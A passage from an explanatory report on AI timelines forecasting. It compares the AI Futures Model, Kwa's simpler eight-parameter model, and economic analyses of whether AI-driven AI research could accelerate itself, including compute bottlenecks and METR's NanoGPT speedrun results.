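| 2.3× | Edelman and Ho's delays, with chips improving 49% a year | 10 months |
| 1.5× | Flat spending, with chips improving 49% a year | 21 months |

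The 49% is Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar since 2023. In the paper's slow period, compute doubles about every 19 months, which is close to the last row. The paper's longest delays therefore require nearly flat spending, a much more severe slowdown than long construction times would cause.

Developers can also soften a slowdown by moving compute from experiments to training, which Edelman and Ho expected could keep training compute growing 5× a year for another year or two. The paper's main equation leaves this out because it assumes that training and experiments each get a constant share of compute. Suppose total compute grows 2× a year and training's share rises from 10% to 20% over two years. With λ/β at 0.95, horizons would grow about a fifth faster than the main equation predicts, until the share stopped rising.

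### Faster progress without faster compute growth

With a ratio of one, the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 would have required compute to grow 10× a year, far faster than it grew at OpenAI or Anthropic. METR also concluded that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express. So the constant ratio that the derivation needs no longer holds.

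A single large advance could raise horizons once and leave the ratio unchanged afterwards. Epoch AI found a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, but the scores of reasoning models then improved two to three times as fast as those of earlier models. Compute may still have contributed after a delay. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the company's faster progress in pretraining during 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation.

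A compute slowdown could still slow the growth of time horizons, but the size of the effect now depends on why the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth rose. Suppose compute grows 4× a year and horizons grow 10×. If each unit of compute growth now produces more horizon growth than before, halving compute growth to 2× a year would lengthen the horizon doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2. If the old ratio still holds and a separate source, such as AI labour, supplies the extra growth, the doubling time would rise to only 5.2 months. AI labour may not be fully separate, however, because AI researchers need compute to run.

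The seven-year delay is now shorter in either case, because models are much closer to a one-month horizon at 80% reliability. Starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, they need about 4.4 more doublings to reach it, if the 80% horizon is still a fifth of the 50% one. At the current rate, they would get there around March 2028, about when the paper expected compute growth to slow. If horizons instead immediately returned to doubling every six months, then slowed to every 19 months from the start of 2028, models would get there in mid-2031, about two and a half years later than with six-month doublings throughout.

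## The AI Futures Model and its simpler rival

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, builds its models around AI speeding up its own development, an effect that Whitfill and colleagues leave out. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates its coding in March 2027 and develops superintelligence later that year. The group has since replaced the timelines model behind the scenario, and Thomas Kwa of METR has built an alternative with about a quarter as many parameters.

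### Doublings that get faster

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used the original model to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per engineer. They started from METR's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes in March 2025, and assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months. They then guessed the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median guess was 10 years and Jurkovic's was six weeks.

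Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to a case in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time *T* and each later one takes *d* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take

*T* · (1 − *d*^*n*) / (1 − *d*)

With *d* at 0.9, the total cannot exceed 10 times *T*, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. This is the growth law from the start of the report applied to the time horizon, with *d* = 2^(−φ). Doubling times that shrink by 10% with each doubling therefore correspond to a feedback exponent of about 0.15.

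Lifland's threshold is about 16 doublings above 15 minutes, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. Those doublings take six years at a constant doubling time, but only three if each is 10% quicker than the one before. The full simulation also adjusted for the cost of running the AI, for models that companies had not yet released, and for AI's help with research. With Lifland's parameters, its median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027.

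### titotal's criticism

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. One objection was that the date of the infinite horizon depends only on *T* and *d*, not on how capable AI is today. Suppose the horizon in March 2025 had been one millisecond instead of 15 minutes. AI would then have needed about 20 more doublings to reach Lifland's threshold. These would add over seven years at a constant doubling time, but only seven months in the accelerating case.

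Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). They think a doubling's speed depends on the horizon AI has already reached, so a forecast that starts from a shorter horizon should also have a longer first doubling. This answers the objection but makes the forecast depend heavily on the current doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval for that time was 2.5 to 9 months. Across that range, the date when the horizon becomes infinite moves from April 2027 to September 2032.

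titotal also argued that the data could not support this particular curve. To show this, titotal fitted two accelerating curves with three parameters each to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that many curves fit, and said that they relied mainly on two conceptual arguments for acceleration.

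An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. If such an AI needs only a finite amount of effective compute, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The skills that long tasks require are another reason to expect such growth. Doubling a one-minute horizon takes mostly specialised knowledge, whereas doubling a 1,000-year horizon takes planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should need less progress.

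These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration eventually, but they don't show that it has begun or how strong it is. Lifland tried to estimate *d* by judging how hard different jumps in task length would be. He got about 0.93 by comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks, and 0.7 by comparing the jump from one to four weeks with the jump from one to four years. So by his own judgement a constant *d* is the wrong form, because the acceleration should be mild at first and strong later. He kept the constant because he found no better function that was equally simple.

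The critique also led to corrections. The code estimated AI's effect on research by interpolating between a present speed-up of 1.1× and 8.5× for a superhuman coder. Halfway between them it gave 3.06×, their geometric mean. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1×, which gives 1.87×. This bug alone had made the median forecast for a superhuman coder nine months too early. Fixing it, along with other changes suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

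Separately, a widely shared graph showed METR's data alongside an accelerating curve that had not come from the model and had the wrong shape because of a coding error. Kokotajlo had cited new METR results as consistent with that curve. He and Lifland apologised, but noted that the model's central path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines. They also conceded that the results were mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, and provided little evidence about whether the doublings were getting faster.

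### From compute to an automated coder

The group released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains how the model forecasts when AI will reach this milestone.

The inputs are projections of the project's computing power and human workforce. People and AI systems write the code for experiments, which run on the project's computers. The model combines coding labour and experiment compute with research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The resulting research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, though ideas get harder to find. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, which lengthens the time horizon and lets AI do more of the coding, speeding up the next round of research. The automated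 coder arrives when the 80% time horizon reaches a required length. Lifland's median for that length is 125 years of human work.

The doubling difficulty growth factor is the *d* of the earlier model, now with a median of 0.92. If one doubling of the horizon requires a tenfold increase in effective compute, the next requires a 10^*d*-fold increase, the one after that a 10^(*d*²)-fold increase, and so on. The factor doesn't include AI's contribution to research, which the model handles separately by making effective compute grow faster.

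The table shows how much *d* matters, assuming an 80% horizon of one hour today, a first doubling that takes six months, and steady growth in effective compute.

| *d* | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 0.92 | 2.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 0.95 | 3.2 years | 6.0 years |
| 1.00 | 3.7 years | 9.0 years |
| 1.05 | 4.3 years | 14 years |

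Raising *d* from 0.90 to 1.05 adds less than two years if the required horizon is one month, but almost ten if it is 125 years. Both *d* and the required horizon are guesses, and an error in *d* matters more when the horizon is longer because *d* acts on more doublings.

In the full model, the effect can be even larger. Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that this factor alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, with the later date corresponding to a *d* of one. Compute growth slows during the 2030s in the model, which further delays any forecast that slips into that decade. With Kokotajlo's parameters, removing the acceleration delays the automated coder less, from 2029 to 2034. If he also assumes that horizons double every four months, as they seemed to be doing in 2025, the date becomes 2030.

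Time-horizon data can't determine the value of *d*. METR's doubling time has fallen from 207 days in the 2019–2025 trend to about 110 in late 2026. If it fell gradually over about nine doublings, each doubling took 7% less time than the last, which is close to the model's median. But a single drop in 2024, with *d* at one before and after, would also explain both figures.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards the jump as the explanation. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones with no theoretical reason to accelerate in this way, and the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning since 2024 could explain this. He thought growth would probably slow once companies could no longer keep up that scaling. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, which is evidence for faster growth than he expected but doesn't distinguish a *d* below one from a jump that lasted.

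### Why the forecasts moved

The new model pushed the dates back by several years, and most of the delay came from changes to the model's structure. With Lifland's median parameters and accelerating horizons, the old model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one gave December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
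|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before full automation of coding | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input to research | 1 year |
| Updated parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

Part of the two-year item was a logical error. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. This left out that faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

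An automated coder is a slightly weaker milestone than a superhuman coder, so its forecast dates are earlier. With Lifland's parameters, the new model gave late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors in the model and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's parameters gave 2029, and he added a year, partly out of caution.

Three months later, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In December, Kokotajlo had listed evidence that would make him expect an earlier date, including horizon growth that continued at the same pace or sped up. By April, METR's revised doubling time and its result for Claude Opus 4.6 both supported an earlier date.

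The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came later that year and described its forecasts as slightly shorter and better supported. It acknowledged that time horizons had serious weaknesses as a basis for the model. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and forecasters disagree strongly about *d*. The update added two other ways to set the effective compute that an automated coder requires. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

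They gave uplift the most weight. The simplest form of this method assumes that the gain in uplift above 1× grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2×, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20× for an automated coder. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Requiring an uplift of 32×, the full model's median, would add less than four months, so uncertainty about the required capability matters much less here than with time horizons.

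The current level and growth rate of uplift are harder to estimate. Kokotajlo treated 1.04×, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound on current uplift, and starting there would extend the 21 months to 44. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a rise from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, which means the gain doubled about every two months. This doubling time was lengthened to about 3.5 months because the second survey followed the introduction of Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. The surveys are also hard to compare, because the 1.25× is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4× is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

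The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the methods are only partly independent, because all three use the same projections of compute and labour, and the same people chose the parameters. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

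Kokotajlo also moved his median one month earlier because of how *AI 2027*'s predictions had held up. The group estimated that progress since the scenario's publication had run at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The forecasts are now explicitly conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown.

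### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa objected that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and depends too much on how time horizons accelerate. He published his alternative in February 2026, after about 15 hours of work. It directly forecasts the share of AI research and development that AI can do, without using time horizons.

The first equation describes how algorithmic efficiency, *S*, grows:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α · *C*^ζ · *S*^(1−β)

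*L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. AI does these tasks fast enough that they never delay the rest, so people work only on the remaining 1 − *f*. If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice the human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much research gains from extra labour and compute, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

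The second equation gives the automated share:

*f* = σ(*v* · (ln(*C* · *S*) − ln *E*))

Here σ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of one, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is the speed of automation. Raising effective compute by a factor of *e*^(1/*v*) increases the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 73%. If 1/*v* is 3, that requires a 20-fold increase in effective compute.

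Kwa describes his values as educated guesses based on other timelines models and on asking around.

| Input | Value or range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of *S* in January 2026 | 5× a year | Educated guess |
| 1/*v* | 1.5–4.2 | Educated guess; David Rein of METR suggested 2.1–4.2 |
| *f* in January 2026 | 25–50% | Educated guess, equivalent to an uplift of 1.33–2× |
| Labour's part of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 | Educated guess |
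| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8–1 | Educated guess |
| β | 0.3–1 | Educated guess |
| Human labour, *L* | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | Assumed path |
| Compute, *C* | 2.6× a year until 2029, then slowing from 2× in 2030 to 1.25× in 2058 | Epoch AI's estimates at first, then close to the AI Futures Model |

The program draws the uncertain values independently from triangular distributions, runs the equations forward and repeats. In the median run, AI becomes able to do 99% of AI research and development in late 2032. In most runs, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035.

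Kwa chose several assumptions to make the forecast conservative. The automated share of tasks never reaches 100%, the model leaves out any gains from AI having better research taste, and abundant work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another. Kwa's parameter ranges also rule out runaway growth in efficiency. The logistic formula makes uplift, 1/(1 − *f*), equal to 1 + (*CS*/*E*)^*v*. When nearly all tasks are automated, the growth rate of *S* is therefore proportional to *S*^(α*v* − β), where α*v* − β is the feedback exponent. Within Kwa's ranges, α is at most 0.35 and *v* at most 0.67, so α*v* is at most 0.23. Since β is at least 0.3, the exponent is always negative. Efficiency still grows very quickly because compute and staff keep growing and automation multiplies the staff's output.

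### How long the last tasks take

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, you can solve the second equation by hand. Kwa's starting growth rates are 5× a year for efficiency and 2.6× a year for compute, which multiply to 13×. Suppose AI can do 37.5% of the tasks, the middle of his range, at the start of 2026.

The log odds, ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)), rise linearly with time. They are ln(0.375/0.625) = −0.51 when *f* is 37.5% and ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 when *f* is 99%, a difference of 5.11. They rise by *v* · ln 13 each year, which is 0.855 if 1/*v* is 3, so going from 37.5% to 99% takes 5.11/0.855, or about six years.

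| 1/*v* | Years from 37.5% to 99% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | Start of 2029 |
| 3 | 6.0 | Start of 2032 |
| 4.2 | 8.4 | Mid-2034 |

This calculation holds growth in effective compute constant at 13× a year. In the full model, automation speeds up research, but progress slows as ideas get harder to find and compute grows more slowly after 2029. These effects roughly cancel out in the middle case, where the answer is within a year of Kwa's median.

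The starting share matters less than *v*. With 1/*v* at 3, reaching 99% takes 6.7 years from 25% and 5.4 years from 50%. The target matters more, since going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 2.7 years, as does each further tenfold cut in the work left to people. This curve never reaches 100%, so a model that uses it has no date for full automation. The AI Futures Model's curve levels off above 100%, by default at 105%, so AI does all the coding at some finite capability.

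Kwa's sensitivity analysis varies one parameter at a time and draws the others from their ranges. Higher values of β and 1/*v* delay 99% automation the most. The median date is later than 2036 only if 1/*v* exceeds 3.6, and it is still 2034 when β is 0.9. How returns are divided between labour and compute makes little difference because both grow quickly. A commenter added further bottlenecks to the model and found that these delayed the result by perhaps two years, much less than the effect of changing the shape of the automation curve or the pace of compute growth.

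The AI Futures Project's simple uplift method uses the same curve in another form. Uplift minus one equals (*CS*/*E*)^*v*, so it grows exponentially whenever effective compute does. If effective compute grows 13× a year, Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time corresponds to a 1/*v* of about 1.5, the fastest value in Kwa's range. The comparison is rough because Kokotajlo's uplift covers only coding, which AI may automate sooner than the rest of research.

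A series of uplift measurements would give the product of *v* and the growth rate of effective compute, but not their separate values. If efficiency grows 10× a year, as Epoch AI's Ho estimated, the same uplift data imply a larger 1/*v*, and the simple forecast does not change. A forecaster who raises the growth rate without adjusting *v* would shorten the six-year example to 4.7 years without justification.

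### A model with no past to test it on

A backtest would fit Kwa's model to early data and score its predictions of later data. Kwa writes that this probably isn't feasible, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025. The model's main effect is almost absent from the earlier data, so very different values of *v* would fit that data equally well.

He offered a rough substitute in the comments on *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, the version of his note posted on the forum LessWrong. If the automated share was at most 20% at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, its log-odds rose by at least 0.88 that year. At that rate, the share would reach 99% within another 5.8 years, nearly the same as in the example where 1/*v* is 3.

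But the 37.5% came from an estimated uplift of 1.6× on the AI Futures Project's website. Lifland then corrected that estimate to 1.8×, which raises the share to 44% and shortens the wait to 4.1 years. A correction of 0.2 to one guess moved the date by more than a year and a half, so this check can't replace a backtest.

Lifland doubted that uplift gave much tighter estimates than time horizons, and thought Kwa's model assigned an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than his model's output implied. Another commenter objected that removing an uncertain parameter doesn't remove the uncertainty. Kwa replied that the AI Futures Model's uncertain parameters had no real empirical basis either, and that researchers could measure uplift directly.

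Kwa's model has only eight parameters, so readers can check its main result with a calculator and see which guesses affect it most. Someone would probably have caught the interpolation bug in the *AI 2027* model sooner if that model had been this simple. But Kwa's range of dates is narrower partly because he fixes the form of the automation curve. If the last tasks are much harder to automate than the early ones, the true curve will flatten before 99%, and no value of *v* in his model can represent that.

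The AI Futures Model can represent more possibilities. It can be used to forecast what happens after coding is automated, estimate the effect of limits on compute, and trace a five-year revision to particular assumptions. titotal thought the original model was already too complicated for so few data. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that they would otherwise have to adjust for the missing factors by intuition, and that explicit parameters are easier to criticise. Those are good reasons to write the guesses down, but writing them down doesn't make them better supported. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same equations and see largely the same evidence, yet their median forecasts for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work were about as far apart in the later 2026 update as before.

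## Estimating how strongly AI research feeds on itself

The forecasts in the last section relied heavily on guesses about how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, splits that effect into separate links and examines which can be measured. Using rough numbers, it finds that the feedback is probably still too weak to keep progress accelerating without growth in other inputs, though fairly small changes to those numbers would reverse the result.

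### Splitting the feedback into links

In the paper's simplest model, the pace at which human researchers improve algorithms depends on how many researchers there are and how efficient the algorithms already are. Growth speeds up if a 1% rise in efficiency raises the yearly output of improvements by more than 1% with the same staff. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the corresponding increase has been well below 1%, so steady growth has required more and more researchers.

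The baseline model adds a second route. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Elasticities multiply along a route and add across routes:

total feedback = direct effect of past progress + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new improvements)

If the total exceeds one, progress speeds up even when compute, staff and all other outside inputs stay constant. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%. If 1% more capability yields 0.25% more improvements, the total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.9 and growth slows. If it yields 0.35% more, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. Burtsev expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, which must exceed one for improvements to amplify themselves.

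Full automation of research doesn't guarantee acceleration, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Even if research accelerates, the rest of the economy may not, because AI could become much better at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at other work.

To apply the condition to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then has three factors:

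return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when effort rises 1%. If efficiency has been growing steadily, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

### A loose calibration

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has tripled every year. Staff and experiment compute have also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across published models, multiplying training compute by *e* is associated with a gain of about 6.5 points, and they assume that efficiency has the same effect as compute. For the product of the three factors to exceed one, each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

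The 15% also follows from a simpler calculation. Efficiency triples each year, which adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about seven, ECI points, and this has required research effort to triple each year too. For AI to keep the process going by itself, a gain of seven points must triple research effort, which works out to about 15% per point.

The paper compares this threshold with reported productivity gains. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain from AI in engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. That is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly 12-fold gain over the same 16 points.

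Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains. Those gains also apply only to the human part of research. If salaries make up a third of research spending and effort responds to each input in proportion to its share of spending, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency grows 10× a year, as Epoch AI's Ho estimated, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9%. But that growth rate doesn't fit well with the 6.5-point estimate, because together they imply that algorithms alone add 15 ECI points a year. That is nearly the whole gain between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which took more than a year and came partly from extra compute. The 6.5 comes from a regression across models, and such regressions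 tend to attribute some of the gains from better algorithms to compute. If efficiency grew faster than 3×, the 6.5 is probably too high, and the threshold would fall less than the simple calculation suggests.

The least certain factor is the effect of capability on research effort. Uplift studies compare people working with and without AI, but the model requires an estimate of the gain from replacing one AI with a slightly better one. That gain has probably been rising, so an average over 16 points may be a poor estimate of the gain at the latest point. In a METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

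The paper also suggests an indirect way to estimate this factor. Older work on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of the AI. Multiplying that percentage by AI's share of research spending gives the effect on total effort. At 30%, AI would have to account for just over half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and at 15% even the whole budget would fall just short. The companies have not published that share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

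Cunningham and colleagues list other data they would like AI companies to publish:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, which would improve estimates of efficiency growth
- research spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI
- the share of technical advances that AI produces
- randomised trials that give research teams different amounts of labour and compute

They suggest that a company could make the trials cheaper by varying AI labour instead of human labour. It could also ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

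### Returns to software research

Other researchers ask what would happen after AI takes over all the research, if compute stayed fixed. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is two, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient.

By this definition, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. At *r* = 1, the work and the workforce both double, and the doubling time stays the same. At *r* = 2, the work grows only 1.41-fold, so the next doubling takes 29% less time. At *r* = 0.5, the work grows fourfold, so the next doubling takes twice as long.

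Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a model around this calculation for the research organisation Forethought. They allow for researchers duplicating one another's work and for the fixed amount of compute they share. This changes the ratio of successive doubling times to

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

where *p* sets how much extra researchers speed up progress. At their median of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by 23%. The threshold is still *r* = 1, but *r* now includes the penalty for fixed compute.

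Their median for *r* is 1.2, and their range is 0.4 to 3.6. They started from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the research workforce. They then adjusted this in several ways, such as by counting gains in capability and thinking speed as extra copies of the AI.

The table shows how the forecast changes with *r*. It uses their median assumption that software progress becomes eight times as fast when AI takes over research, which cuts the doubling time from three months to 11 days. It leaves out any ceiling on efficiency.

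| *r* | Change in doubling time per doubling | Doublings in 3 months | Doublings in 6 months | Time to divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +5% | 7 | 12 | never |
| 1.0 | none | 8 | 16 | never |
| 1.2 | −3% | 9 | 23 | 11 months |
| 1.4 | −6% | 10 | 43 | 6.5 months |

After three months, the two forecasts differ by only a few doublings. After six months, software is about 4,000 times as efficient as at the start if *r* is 0.8 and several million times as efficient if *r* is 1.2. An error of 0.4 in *r* is small compared with Davidson and Houlden's range, but it is enough to change the forecast from growth that slows down to growth that diverges within a year.

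A single assumption can cause an error of that size. The median *r* of 1.2 depends on labour accounting for half of the response to research inputs and compute for the other half. If labour's share is a third, *r* falls to 0.8. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill (2025), gives a third as its central estimate, derived from AI companies' spending.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated the returns using two measures of research input. The number of published papers gave central values above one in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, while OpenAI's staff and compute gave about 0.96. These figures don't include the penalty for fixed compute, which cuts them all by about two-thirds, to below one.

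Neither method measures research input well. Counting language papers leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out academic research, whose inputs have probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of *r*. Both methods also rely on an average growth rate for efficiency, because nobody has a detailed yearly series.

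Davidson and Houlden's full model caps software efficiency at a level that would take 6 to 16 years to reach at recent rates of progress, and *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. In the middle case, *r* starts at 1.2 and drops below one after about seven doublings, so growth stops accelerating and starts to slow long before software reaches the limit. The model gives a roughly 60% chance that a year of AI progress after full automation would equal more than three years at recent rates, and about a 20% chance that it would equal more than ten.

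The speed-up at full automation is also largely a guess. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2× to 32×. One of their sources is a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct estimates imply a 10× speed-up in software progress, while their estimates of separate sources of speed-up imply 28×. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper worried that readers would mistake the formal model for evidence that constrains the forecast. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

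### Whether AI labour can replace compute

The main objection to self-sustaining acceleration is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need compute. If a company runs a million AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, each gets very little compute for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute.

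Suppose labour and compute start out equally important and labour then grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort grows about 30-fold, and if σ is 1, it grows 10-fold. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, and more labour can't raise it beyond that. Davidson and Houlden assume a σ of 1. If σ is below 1, a high *r* measured while both inputs were growing can't sustain an acceleration, because extra AI labour eventually contributes almost nothing.

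Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, chip rental prices and research compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies respond to a 1% change in relative price by changing their ratio of compute to staff by more than 1%, σ is above one and compute and staff are substitutes.

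They estimated σ under two assumptions about what research needs:

| What researchers need | Estimated σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments close to the size of the leading models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The first result implies that AI labour could replace compute fairly easily. In the second, each useful experiment takes more compute as the leading models grow, so companies needed the extra compute just to run the same number of experiments. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

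We can't tell from the data which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio was different but constant, σ would not be biased, but it would be if the ratio changed over time. The assumption also determines the number of large experiments, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. They describe the results as robust, but calculating chip prices differently reduced the first estimate to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of one.

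Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reply to the objection that a fixed stock of chips limits experiments. They argue that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more experiments as software improved. This argument depends on small experiments predicting what will happen in large models. If researchers must test ideas at nearly full scale, better algorithms raise the effective compute of the experiments and of the leading models by the same factor, so the number of full-scale experiments a company can run stays the same.

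Compute could also limit how much new algorithms help. Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of better algorithms depend on scale. If so, AI researchers could discover methods that bring little improvement until training runs get larger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have favoured such methods because they expected compute to keep growing. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, so past results may exaggerate this limit.

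A narrower bottleneck could appear even with plenty of compute. If training has two parts that use equal resources and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, however quickly AI improves that part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, which could produce short spurts of growth that end when the other parts start to use most of the resources.

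### The cost of improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun

Researchers can also measure AI's effect on research by giving it a research problem and recording its progress, as METR did with the NanoGPT speedrun. The resulting expenditure horizons, the budgets above which people are cheaper than AI, depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress, as METR (2026) shows:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
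|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's main cost estimate of $2,500 comes from interviews with two contributors and a language model's guesses at the hours behind each entry. The speed-ups don't depend on this estimate. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The models mostly tried adjusting settings, and the maintainer rejected several changes that fitted the contest's target too closely.

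These results suggest a weak feedback loop, at least for AI working alone. They don't cover people working with AI, who may do better than either does alone. The Decoder notes that METR did not test the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

The speedrun also provides evidence on whether ideas get harder to find. While human contributors cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, the labour needed for each 1% gain stayed about the same. Taken literally, this means that past progress did not make further progress harder, in which case even weak feedback from AI would be self-sustaining. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The data also cannot rule out that progress became harder. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the labour needed for each 1% gain would rise by only 19% when speed doubles, far too little to detect with such rough estimates of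 working hours.

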